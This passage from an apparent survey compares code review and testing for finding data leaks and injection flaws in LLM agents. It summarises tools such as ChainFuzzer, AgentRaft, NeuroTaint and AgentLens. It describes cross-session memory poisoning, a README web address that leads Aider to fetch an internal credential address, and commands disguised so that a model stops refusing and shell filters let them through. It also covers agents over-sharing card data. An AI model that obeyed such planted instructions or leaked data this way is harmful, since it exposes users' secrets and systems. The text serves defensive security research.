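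The test also has to run long enough to cover both the storing and the later use of data. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes attacks on an agent's memory as storing harmful data in one run and retrieving it in another. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 2,254 test conversations on the agent OpenClaw with eleven models. Attacks spread over several turns exposed far more risk than single-turn attacks, and tampering with the agent's memory remained dangerous even with the leading proprietary models. In Alice's case, a tester who stopped once the agent had saved the note would record a pass, because nothing leaks until Alice asks for the email a week later.

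Even when data leaks, the test may not show which path it took. In an experiment in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), one model wrote to a shared memory and another read from it, and data leaked in half of 80 runs. The second model had probably found the malicious document in a shared document collection, where it was still stored, although the attack appeared to pass through the memory. Because of a bug, the memory tool had saved only the entry's name and none of its text. Alice's tester can avoid this confusion by checking what the note contains and deleting Bob's mail before the second request.

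### The same path on paper

A reviewer could find Alice's leak by listing every place where the agent stores data and treating each one as both a sink and a source. Here, `save_note` is the sink for any data that can reach it, and `read_note` is the source of any data it returns. This gives the reviewer two short paths, one from mail to notes and one from notes to email. The reviewer can join them at the store to get the full path, and then only has to check whether the data keeps its label as it passes through the store.

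This method predates language-model agents. In *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, Dahse and Holz (2014) automated it for websites that store an attacker's input and use it dangerously later. Their analyser matched the places where a program writes to databases and session data with the places where it reads from them, and found 159 such vulnerabilities in six popular applications. A testing tool by Kieżun, Guo and colleagues used the same idea, generating attacks on web applications and tracking tainted data through the database while the program ran.

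*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) describes an analyser that applies the method to agents. It extracts tool calls, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents from the source code. A language model then lists the possible leakage paths and marks the sensitive data on them, such as credentials or personal details.

For Alice's four tools, reading the code is probably quicker than testing, because the reviewer has only one store to consider and can see the lost label in two lines of code. Testing becomes more useful when there are dozens of stores and the reviewer can't tell which of the joined paths an agent would follow.

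### How far developers' own tests reach

Few projects seem to have tests like the one with the planted code. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the code, settings and tests of 157 open-source agents. They found that tests rarely covered failures involving several tool calls, and developers seldom turned a known risk into an end-to-end check. In 152 of the projects, an agent had more than one route to similar powers, such as a shell and a file tool. Developers did not always apply the same controls to every route.

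In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured test coverage in ten widely used agents. They concentrated on code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, such as the code that looks up a requested tool and passes it arguments. On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of the branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. The researchers also planted small faults in this code, and the tests detected an average of 34% of them.

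Better test coverage would help find many bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that accounts for how an agent's components expect to exchange data. It detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best existing generator detected two. It also found 122 bugs in current versions, and developers had confirmed 69 of them.

Line coverage is a poor measure of whether tests have explored data paths. The four unit tests for Alice's agent can reach 100% coverage by running every line of all four tools, without passing mail through the notes.

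### Working back from a dangerous call

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, built a tool that automatically looks for unsafe sequences of tool calls. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's machine. Wu and colleagues say that earlier tools, including AgentFuzz, mostly tested one tool call at a time.

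ChainFuzzer first scans the code of every tool for dangerous operations, meaning those that run commands, execute code, fetch web addresses, fill in templates or query databases. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can affect what the operation does, so it drops a tool that always runs the same command. This left 199 of the 998 tools in 20 popular open-source agent applications.

From each of these, ChainFuzzer works backward to find tools that could supply the input. It links two tools if one returns a value, such as a web address, that fits a parameter of the other. It also links them if one can write to a file or database that the other can read, which would connect `save_note` to `read_note`. These rules connect too many tools, so a language model discards sequences that make no sense as part of a real task. This left 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 by hand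 and found every link correct in 183.

Even a correct chain is only a prediction, and agents usually don't follow one when asked. ChainFuzzer writes a request that lists the steps in order, runs the agent and compares the recorded calls with the intended chain. If the agent tried to run a file that didn't exist yet, for instance, ChainFuzzer adds an instruction to create it and keeps the part of the request that worked. It repeats this until the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

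Wu and colleagues measured the effect of repairing the requests on 200 chains, with ten runs for each. The agents followed the chain in 27.05% of runs with the original requests and 95.45% with the repaired ones. ChainFuzzer produced reliable requests for 2,213 of the full set of 2,388 chains.

ChainFuzzer then places a harmful test input either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool will read, and checks for an effect at the end of the chain. Models often refuse such inputs, so ChainFuzzer also tries variations of them. The reasoning is that a weakness in the tools remains even when a particular model refuses to trigger it.

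It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. It found only 63 without the step that builds chains, and 96 without the step that repairs requests. Finding most of the vulnerabilities therefore required both knowing the path and getting the agent to follow it. The study ran for 68 hours, or about three and a half hours per application.

The strength of the evidence varies across the 365 findings. For the 121 that involve running commands, ChainFuzzer required only that the harmful input influence the command the tool was about to run. For the other types, it also checked for an effect, such as a request to an internal network address.

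The harmful input came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content, as in prompt injection, in the other 140. Whether the user cases are flaws depends on where the agent runs, because a user gains something by getting an agent to run commands on a company's server but not on their own laptop. The repaired requests make the outside-content cases look somewhat worse than they are. An attacker who controls only a web page can't also write the user's request, so the attack works only if a user happens to ask for a task that takes the agent through the same steps.

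ChainFuzzer would probably not report Alice's leak, even though it can link the two note tools. It looks for outside input that controls a dangerous operation, and its list of dangerous operations does not include sending an email.

### Sending more than the user asked for

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for private data that leaks through ordinary tools, with no attacker involved. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent calls `read_file`, which returns the complete record, and then emails the auditor the card number and security code as well.

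They call this data over-exposure and define it with four sets. D_total is everything the source returned, D_trans is the part of it that the agent sent to a third party, D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is anything else that the task can't do without. The over-exposed data is

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total,

where the backslash means "leaving out". In the example, the agent sent four fields, the user intended two of them and the task needed nothing more, so D_OE contains the card number and the security code.

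Labels like those in Alice's agent are too coarse for this case. If the whole record has one label, the check either gives the auditor all of it or blocks all of it, including the date.

AgentRaft first builds a graph of which tools can pass data to which others. It compares the types of values that each function accepts and returns, then has a language model check whether each match makes sense. It then lists every route from a function that reads private data to one that sends data to a third party. For each route, it generates a realistic file, chooses which fields the user wants to share (D_int), and then writes the request. Because D_int is set before the request is written, nobody has to guess the user's intentions afterwards.

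While the agent runs, AgentRaft records the data at the source, at each tool in between and at the sink. If the agent rewords a field, a language model matches it to the original. Three other models then vote on whether the task needed each extra field the agent sent.

Lin and colleagues built four test agents with tools modelled on popular ones from a public marketplace. AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 routes, and people who checked the recordings agreed with 295 of those reports (92.48%). Lin and colleagues couldn't determine what share of all leaking routes AgentRaft had found, because nobody had a complete list.

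A test on one of the four agents compared how many of 76 confirmed leaking routes guided and unguided requests found. The table shows the results for 150 requests of each kind.

| Requests | Who judged the data | Leaking routes found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model without the graph | One model | 7 of 76 |
| Written by a model without the graph | Three models voting | 9 of 76 |
| Based on routes in the graph | One model | 44 of 76 |
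| Based on routes in the graph | Three models voting | 75 of 76 |

Even after 300 requests, the unguided versions had found less than 20% of the 76 routes. This is strong evidence that a tester should choose paths before running the agent. However, AgentRaft's score of 98.68% is a poor measure of how many leaks it misses in general. AgentRaft had reported all 76 routes earlier and people had confirmed them, so the list excluded any leak it could not detect.

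Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. They gave all five the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tried each route with five requests. The agents completed the route at least once in 2,337 tests, and 759 of these (32.48%) showed over-exposure.

The five agents over-exposed data at very different rates, although the possible routes were the same in each. Claude Code did so in about 12% of the runs that completed a route, and Codex in about 34%. Reading the tools' code couldn't have revealed this difference, which came from how each agent prepares and passes on what it has read. Lin and colleagues had replaced the agents' usual models, so the rates don't describe the products as people normally use them.

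The figure of 759 also rests mainly on the models' votes, since people inspected only some of the recordings from these five agents. If the votes were wrong as often as in the earlier check, about 57 of the 759 would be false alarms. A recording can show that an agent sent a card number, but deciding whether the task needed it takes judgement, and three models may make the same mistake. Voting did reduce errors in a sample from one test agent. The three models together missed 3 of 168 over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged 4 others, while each model alone missed 16 to 22 and wrongly flagged 8 to 22.

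AgentRaft can miss two kinds of leak even if the models vote correctly. It examines the content of outgoing data, so it would miss the leak through `request_quote`, where the supplier learns something just from receiving a form. Its graph also links tools mainly through what they return and accept. `save_note` returns nothing that `read_note` needs, so the graph could easily lack the link between them, which is the one that matters in Alice's agent. Lin and colleagues compared AgentRaft's graphs with correct ones they drew up by hand and found that it had missed 67 of 720 links, typically because a function's description did not show the dependency.

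### Looking for influence in a recorded run

Tracking planted codes does not reveal when an agent rewords a secret, or when a stranger's web page leads it to choose a different tool. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to detect such cases in recordings of completed runs.

NeuroTaint keeps a graph of where each piece of data came from. When an agent saves data to memory, NeuroTaint stores a record of the data's origin with it and restores that record when the agent reads the data back, even in a later session. With the two note tools, that record would supply the information that `save_note` discards.

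When the agent reaches a sink, NeuroTaint compares what the agent sent with every source that could have contributed. It looks first for a planted code, then for shared stretches of text, then for similar meaning. It also compares long pages piece by piece, because one malicious sentence has little effect on a long page's overall meaning.

If none of this finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source affected the agent's decision. It replaces the source with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. This resembles a paired-run test, except that the language model predicts the result of the second run and the agent isn't run again. This takes one query instead of hundreds of runs, but the prediction can be wrong.

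It also can't measure small differences in probability, like the one in the `request_quote` example, because the model considers one recorded request and answers yes or no.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source was supposed to reach or influence a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that mostly treats any known path from a source to a sink as a flow.

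| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a real flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source affects only the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| All without a flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Source and output share a topic, but no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint therefore missed 13 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block calls that might be unsafe, so its over-flagging is partly intended. It scored low between sessions because labels were lost in memory, as in Alice's notes. Costa and colleagues' rule is that whatever a tool writes should keep its label, so a system that applied this rule to its memory should do better.

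NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output happened to share a topic with the source, but in only two of the other 186 scenarios without a flow. This matters because real agents often read and write about the same subject. If 1 run in 100 contained a real flow, NeuroTaint would catch about 94 of the 100 flows in 10,000 runs. It would also raise about 790 false alarms if the remaining runs had the same mix as the benchmark's scenarios without a flow, or about 55 if they resembled the plainest scenarios, where it was wrong once in 180.

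The method is also limited to flows that occur in the recorded runs. The main results used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model. When Cai and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged only about 55% of the scenarios that were supposed to contain a flow. They attribute this largely to the stronger model stopping before it reached the sink. But the path is still there in the agent's design, and a different model or a more persuasive attacker might cause data to flow through it.

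### A path missing from the map

ChainFuzzer and AgentRaft use code analysis to choose a path and then run the agent to confirm it, much as AgentFlow proposed. Without the analysis, most runs would test harmless sequences, as happened with the unguided requests. A reviewer still needs the runs to tell which of thousands of plausible paths an agent will follow.

Running an agent can also guide static analysis. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests recording representative runs and using the records to rank a static analyser's warnings. A warning about a value would move up the list if that value went from the model's output into a command, and down if nothing from the user, the model or a tool ever influenced it. Moving warnings down is riskier, because an attacker will try to cause a run that isn't representative.

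However, testing only paths chosen from a map misses any dependency the map omits. The nightly script that copies Alice's budget is not one of the agent's tools, so neither ChainFuzzer nor AgentRaft would include it in a chain, and NeuroTaint would have no record of where the copied figures came from.

By planting codes in files, a tester can find leaks without a map of the data paths. The tester puts a different code in every sensitive file, lets the nightly script run on the test machine as it does in normal use, and gives the agent a range of everyday tasks. They then search everything that leaves the company for the codes. If the budget's code appears in an email, the tester has found a leak through a script they may never have heard of, and a reviewer knows which file to start from.

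## Which method found more when both were tried on the same agents?

In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried three tools on the same two agents. A tool that only reads code and a fuzzer, which runs the agent, each found three real vulnerabilities. The paper's own tool, AgentLens, reads the code and then runs the agent, and it found 19. In an earlier comparison on 20 agents, the same fuzzer found 34 vulnerabilities and a different code-reading tool found 10. Neither comparison included a human reviewer, and in both, the developers of the tool that found the most vulnerabilities did the scoring.

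### What the three tools do

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that scans Python code, settings files and stored credentials without running the agent. In the code, it looks for functions whose input reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command, but it cannot follow a value from one function to another. On a benchmark that its developers built, it found 40 of 42 flaws and raised six false alarms. However, 22 of the 42 were exposed credentials or unsafe settings, which a program can often find without tracking data. A careful human reviewer would follow a value much further, so these results are weak evidence about code review in general.

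*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that also starts by reading the agent's code. It finds every place where the code performs a dangerous operation and traces the functions that lead there. A language model then writes a prompt that should make the agent call those functions. AgentFuzz runs the agent, scores how close it came to the operation, and rewrites the prompt. It can reword the request so that the agent picks a different tool, or work out what value an argument needs to satisfy a condition in the code. Once a run reaches the dangerous operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and reports a flaw only if that command reaches the operation too. Each attack has to work with a single prompt.

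AgentLens does more analysis before it runs the agent. It builds a graph of the agent's components, with edges showing where one component calls another or passes it data. It marks the agent's protections on this graph, along with likely weaknesses identified from public vulnerability reports and a language model's analysis of the code. It then lists paths that start where an outsider can supply text and end at a dangerous operation. For each path, a language model writes an attack and a conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks whether the harm occurs. ChainFuzzer and AgentRaft also choose paths before running the agent.

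### Opposite results on Langflow and Aider

Langflow is a program for building agents with little coding, and Aider is a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Lv and colleagues collected each tool's reports on Langflow and Aider and checked them by hand.

| Tool | Method | Langflow | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Reads only | 0 | 3 |
| AgentFuzz | Reads to choose targets, then tries single prompts | 3 | 0 |
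| AgentLens | Reads to find paths, then tries whole conversations | 11 | 8 |

On Langflow, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as real credentials. On Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls leading to 44 dangerous operations. Lv and colleagues discarded those that lay outside Aider's normal use or that an attacker could not realistically exploit. AgentFuzz generated 30 starting prompts for the rest, but none reached a dangerous operation. Its developers had evaluated it on agents that, unlike Aider, have a web service.

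The code-reading tool and the fuzzing tool had three findings each, on different agents, which is far too few to rank one method above the other. The gap between these two tools and AgentLens is large enough to take seriously, but AgentLens also had a newer design and more ways to deliver an attack.

### Twenty agents and a short list of dangerous functions

Testing outperformed code review more clearly in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. They tried AgentFuzz, a testing tool, and LLMSmith, a static analyser, on 20 popular agents. LLMSmith reports a flaw wherever it finds a chain of calls from the agent's public interface to a dangerous function.

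AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms. LLMSmith found 10 of those 34 and raised 332 false alarms. In the experiments on ordinary software, the methods found mostly different flaws, but here AgentFuzz found everything LLMSmith did, probably because both tools look for the same kind of flaw.

LLMSmith missed 25 of the 35 known vulnerabilities. It missed 16 of them because its list of dangerous functions had only three entries. With a longer list it might have found up to 26 vulnerabilities, although it would probably have raised more false alarms. The other nine misses came from functions that the agent selects only while it runs.

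Liu and colleagues then checked AgentFuzz by manually examining the code at 83 of the places it had classed as safe. In 78, a user's prompt could not control the dangerous operation, and in four a strict check protected it. The last was a real flaw in an agent called Devika, which stores the attacker's text and uses it dangerously only in a second interaction. Alice's notes leak in the same two stages, and a fuzzer that sends one prompt at a time can't find either flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the places it classed as safe, but an estimate based on one case is very rough.

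### Seventy paths in five coding agents

Lv and colleagues' main experiment used AgentLens alone, on five open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Weak points marked on the graph | Paths tested | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The 44 confirmed vulnerabilities are 62.86% of the paths. The share was 100% in Goose and 42% in Aider, so the average is a poor guide to how AgentLens would perform on another agent. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes.

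Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so Lv and colleagues measured AgentLens's detection rate on another agent, OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of the 20 publicly recorded vulnerabilities they had collected. They chose vulnerabilities that they could reproduce and that had clear consequences, which favours a tool that works by reproducing flaws. The training data for the language model inside AgentLens may also have included the public records, but the same model on its own found at most two of the 20.

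The researchers also tested AgentLens on Aider with one part removed at a time: the marked weaknesses, the information about Aider's protections, the graph, or the conversation built up before each attack. Each reduced version found fewer vulnerabilities than the full system, which found eight. The version without information about Aider's protections, for example, wrote attacks that Aider's character filter blocked.

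This is good evidence that reading the code helps a tester choose and write attacks. It can't show how much running the agent contributed, because a version that never ran it could not confirm any vulnerabilities and would score zero by definition. Small differences between versions also mean little, because the full system's own results varied. When it repeated its attacks on Aider five times using the same graph, it found seven vulnerabilities in four runs and eight in the other.

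### A web address in a README file

One of the Aider vulnerabilities shows what each of the two stages does. Many cloud servers can reach an internal web address that returns their credentials. An attacker can put this address in a project's README file and describe it as the location of documentation, and Aider may then fetch it.

The graph supplied this path through Aider's code:

`main` → `check_for_urls` → `cmd_web` → `scrape`

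`check_for_urls` finds web addresses in a request and asks the user whether to fetch them, and `scrape` fetches them. Neither function checks whether the address is internal, and someone reading only one of them could easily assume that the other does. The graph showed both omissions on one path, with the user's confirmation as the only protection.

AgentLens then wrote a four-turn conversation asking Aider to read the README, write a function that fetches the documentation, write a test for that function, and run the test. In the second turn, AgentLens also asked Aider to fetch the address to check the connection. Aider's scraper sent the request once the user confirmed it.

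The run proved that the confirmation did not stop the request. During the run, Aider also wrote a new function with the same missing check and saved it to the project. No reviewer could have read that function in advance.

However, the user helped the attack by asking Aider to check the connection, which an attacker who controls only the README can't make them do. The evidence also shows only that Aider sent requests to the address, not that anyone stole credentials.

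Lv and colleagues note that 12 of their findings have entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. These entries add little independent support. The Aider report, *paul-gauthier Aider 0.86.3 Server-Side Request Forgery*, came from tchen200311 (2026), a user name that matches the email address of one of AgentLens's developers. NVD's *CVE-2026-10177 Detail* (2026) gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.1 and places it in `api_docs.py`, the file Aider wrote during the test, so a developer who relied on the entry would look in the wrong place. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026), an entry for Roo-Code, similarly names `malicious_mcp_server.py`, which sounds like part of the attack. It also quotes the developers' reply that they no longer support the program.

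### What a count of validated findings leaves out

Counting only validated findings favours tools that run the agent. If a reviewer correctly lists ten flaws but a tester triggers only six of them, the reviewer's score is six. Some flaws Agent Audit looks for, such as an unnecessarily broad folder permission, may never cause a visible event in a test.

Some of the 26 paths that AgentLens failed to confirm were surely false alarms. Others may be real flaws that needed a sixth turn, or an attack that the language model didn't generate. If half were real, and each path held one flaw, the reading stage located 57 flaws and the running stage confirmed 44 of them.

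Counting every report would cause the opposite problem, since LLMSmith would get credit for 342 reports when only 10 were right. A fairer comparison would have people judge every report from every tool, try hard to trigger each reported flaw, and publish separate counts for flaws they triggered, flaws they could argue for but not trigger, and false alarms.

Of the 12 findings with public entries, six are labeled "code injection", two involve file access outside the permitted folder, and the rest include a database injection and the README attack. These are mostly familiar categories, but some are design flaws that the labels don't identify. In at least two of the "code injection" entries, both in Roo-Code, the agent treats retrieved text or a tool's reply as trusted instructions, which is the same failure to separate data from control as in the plain two-tool agent.

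None of the 12 involves a label that goes missing or a secret that influences which tool an agent calls. The researchers have withheld details of the other 32, including all 20 in Goose and Cline. Their results therefore can't show which method is better at finding faults in an information-flow design.

### Command filters in eleven agents

*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, did examine a security design, though a simpler one. Coding agents run commands through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and many use a filter to block dangerous ones. *GuardFall* reports that these filters check a command's text before the shell rewrites and runs it, so a filter may approve something different from what runs. This is a design flaw because adding more forbidden patterns doesn't fix it.

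Adversa AI's own account of its findings is more varied than SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), which presented them as one flaw shared by ten agents.

| Protection | Agents | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on commands | 5 | Some harmful commands got past |
| The user's approval, with no filter | 3 | A setting lets commands run without approval |
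| A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment | 2 | A setting turns the sandbox off |
| A filter that accounts for most of the shell's rewriting | 1 | Held in its default mode |

In the survey, the researchers first read each agent's source code and found the filter, or found that there wasn't one. They then wrote a targeted test that called the filter directly with 13 to 23 disguised commands. Finally, they ran the agents with a real model and planted instructions, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

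Reading the code was enough to show that three agents had no filter. Someone who knew how shells work could also find the mismatch between filter and shell this way, since the underlying tricks are decades old. The targeted tests showed how much the mismatch mattered in each agent. One filter let through all 16 commands and another 22 of 23, while the two that first split each command into words, as a shell does, let through 2 of 13 and 4 of 18.

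The live runs instead tested whether a model would produce such a command at all. The model refused when the researchers asked directly, but complied when the same command looked like a routine part of the project. A tester who tried only the direct request could have concluded that the agent was safe, even though its filter was broken. Calling the filter directly avoided this mistake because the result did not depend on the model.

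Running the agents also showed the limits of the best design, which belonged to the eleventh agent, Continue. In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked the user about all 24 harmful commands in the live test, and SC Media reported that it blocked every bypass. But when Adversa AI switched Continue's command-line version to automatic mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, because that mode doesn't ask the user.

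## Does code review by AI change the comparison?

AI reviewers find flaws that rule-based analysers miss, and at least one has found a flaw that years of fuzzing had missed. But they also approve programs that fail as soon as someone tries to use them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary bugs in ordinary software, so it applies only indirectly to labels and data paths in agents.

### Eleven web applications

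*Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of looking for bugs in 11 Python web applications totaling 1,156,044 lines of code. Both used the same language model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the first, the model only read the code. Four copies checked each file, one each for logic errors, edge cases, damage to stored data and poor error handling, and another copy then discarded the reports it judged unconvincing.

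The second method added symbolic execution, the technique behind KLEE, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach each branch. The tool used, CrossHair, looks for values that also break a stated rule. For example, if a function subtracts a discount from a price and the rule is that the result is never negative, CrossHair might return a price of 5 and a discount of 8.

Someone normally has to write these rules, called contracts, and a stand-in for the database by hand, but in this pipeline the model wrote both. CrossHair could run 81% of the 5,406 functions that had contracts, compared with 4.5% without the model's preparations.

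The researchers counted a bug only if a test reproduced it in the unmodified application.

| | Reading only | Pipeline with symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reproduced | 1,824 | 1,050 |
| Bugs the other method missed | 1,086 | 312 |
| Most common kind | Wrong output | Crash |

Reading was also cheaper, at about $1,640 including the tests, compared with at least $2,820 for the pipeline. The comparison slightly favors reading, because the pipeline's cost already covered testing the bugs that both methods found.

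The bugs CrossHair itself found were mostly crashes on odd inputs, such as empty text or unusual characters. In the chat program Zulip, for example, it generated a 108-character password. Zulip sets no limit on password length, but the library that measures password strength accepts at most 100 characters, so the request crashed. Someone reading the code can easily miss such a case because a long password looks harmless.

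But CrossHair found only 221 of the pipeline's 1,050 bugs. The model noticed the other 829 while writing contracts, which also involves reading the code. The two methods together found bugs in 2,136 functions, and in all but 45 of these, about 98%, the model had flagged something just by reading the code. The true share is probably a bit lower, because the two methods may have found different bugs in some of the 738 functions where both reported one, and nobody checked.

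Plain reading missed 239 of the bugs that the model noticed while writing contracts. To write a contract, the model has to work out what a function is supposed to do, and people who started from a description of intended behavior also did well in the experiments on health-record systems. A second reading without contracts might also have found some of the 239, but the experiment didn't include one.

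One of the researchers also rated 100 of the reproduced bugs without knowing which method had found each, and judged 72% of the pipeline's and 70% of the reader's to be real. The rate was 82% for bugs that a test had triggered through the running application, but 4 out of 18 for those that appeared only when a test called the function directly. A function may fail on an input that the rest of the application never gives it.

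These are bugs in general, not security design flaws, and the model rated 689 of the pipeline's 1,050 as low in severity. Contracts wouldn't necessarily help with a design flaw either, because, as Granberry and colleagues point out, a contract that is too weak raises no alarm. If the contract for Alice's `save_note` requires only that the note keep its text, it would hold even though the label is gone.

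### Code that passes fixed rules

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) examines how much rule-following analysers leave for an AI reader to find. Two analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged 701 of 1,355 Python code samples and gave no warning on the other 654. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, then read those 654 and listed 394 suspected weaknesses. Another copy of the model tried to exploit each one in an isolated container.

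It succeeded in 120 cases across 83 files, or 12.69% of the files that had passed. With partial successes included, the count is 95 files, or 14.53%.

Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday code. The samples came from three collections built for security research, and one of them, RedCode, supplied 106 of the 120 successes. In SecurityEval, which was assembled by hand, only 2 of 37 suspected flaws were confirmed. The verifying model may also have shared the first copy's errors. It confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers, and Pourleyli and colleagues note that this often requires only showing that the generator isn't cryptographic. But it attacked only the flaws that the first copy had suspected, so the count omits any that the first copy missed.

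The study contrasts static analysis with attacks on running code, but an AI reader had located all 120 weaknesses before any code ran. The two analysers' fixed rules failed, giving no warnings about weak password hashing in any of the 1,355 samples, whereas Finifter had found flaws of this kind by reading. Running the code separated the 120 from 274 other suspected weaknesses. Attacks on those 274 failed in 208 cases, partly worked in 20 and couldn't be judged in 46.

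### A flaw that fuzzers ran past

FFmpeg is a library that decodes video for most browsers and streaming services, and researchers have fuzzed it heavily for years. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in it (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records in a table which slice owns each small block. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and 65,535 means that no slice owns the block. The slice counter has no such limit. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty place next to that slice for part of it and writes outside the memory it should be using.

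According to Anthropic, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. They missed the flaw because a normal video has only a few slices per frame, and random changes to the video are very unlikely to produce 65,536. Someone reading the code can notice that the counter can outgrow the table and work out what input would trigger the flaw, just as a reader could pick out the one special secret among four billion. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had described a similar flaw in CGIF, a GIF library, that could stay hidden even if tests covered every line and branch.

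The FFmpeg case is only limited evidence that reading code works better than running it. Mythos Preview typically read the code to form a suspicion and then ran the program to check it. People had also read the same code for 16 years without noticing the flaw, so the case is as much evidence for this model over human reviewers as for reading over fuzzing. The flaw was fairly minor, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

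Memory errors suit this approach because a standard tool can detect when a program writes where it shouldn't. A design flaw may not cause any behaviour that a fuzzer would recognise as wrong. Anthropic's researchers say that Mythos Preview also found many such flaws, including several ways to bypass login checks, but that they lacked the near-perfect means of confirmation they had for memory errors. They gave no details because the flaws were still unpatched.

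Running the program can also show that a flaw is worse than it looks from reading the code. In the FreeBSD operating system, the source code suggested that a standard protection would stop attackers from exploiting an overflow. The model's attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not apply to that code.

### Twenty audits of a program that hardly worked

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents rebuild ten Linux utilities from their documentation. Some agents wrote the code, and others that had not seen that work audited it. One utility was `make`, which builds programs from source code. The new version passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of audits, yet it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered how much was missing when they used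 it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. Repairing it took about another week.

The auditors could also run the program on inputs of their choice, so what they missed cannot be blamed on reading alone. Tests and audits both relied on a checklist that an agent had extracted from the manual, so an error in the checklist could pass through both. The rebuilt `less`, a program for viewing text, accepted eleven command-line options and then ignored them. Four audits missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. An agent that stores a label but never checks it before sending an email would have the same fault.

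Reading code worked much better when the agents used it to choose what to test. In `dash`, a command shell, they found that recovery from a syntax error could skip the code that resets the parser, and an input they wrote to trigger this caused an infinite loop. In a file-transfer program, an agent found that replies from a remote server went straight to the user's terminal, so a malicious server could send commands disguised as text. This is a path from an untrusted source to a sink, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes would not have reported it.

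The researchers used fuzzing only on the finished programs, not in the audits. It found five failures in the agents' versions and 19 in the human-written ones. Three of the five were in libraries that the agents had not written. Finifter's review had a similar gap in framework code.

### Rules that worked only on paper

In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 100 computer games, each from a long design document. One AI evaluator read the code and scored every rule in the design. A second then wrote programs that played the game to check whether the rules held.

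Play confirmed only 76.8% of the rules to which the code reader had given full marks. The rest include rules that never came into effect during play as well as rules that failed. Play also confirmed 25.7% of the rules to which the reader had given zero, so the reader was sometimes too harsh. In the card game *Siege Deck 2D*, the reader gave full marks to the limit on the size of the player's deck. But during play, the player received a reward and no card was removed, although the limit required it.

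The researchers also tested whether a list of dependencies would make reading more reliable. If a rule had full marks but a rule it depended on did not, they flagged both for a closer look. They tried this on 100 games by one model, using 2,185 rules for which playing the games had given a clear result.

| | Rules marked for inspection | Of the 560 rules that failed in play |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from reading | 771 | 398 (71.1%) |
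| Scores plus dependencies | 1,114 | 449 (80.2%) |

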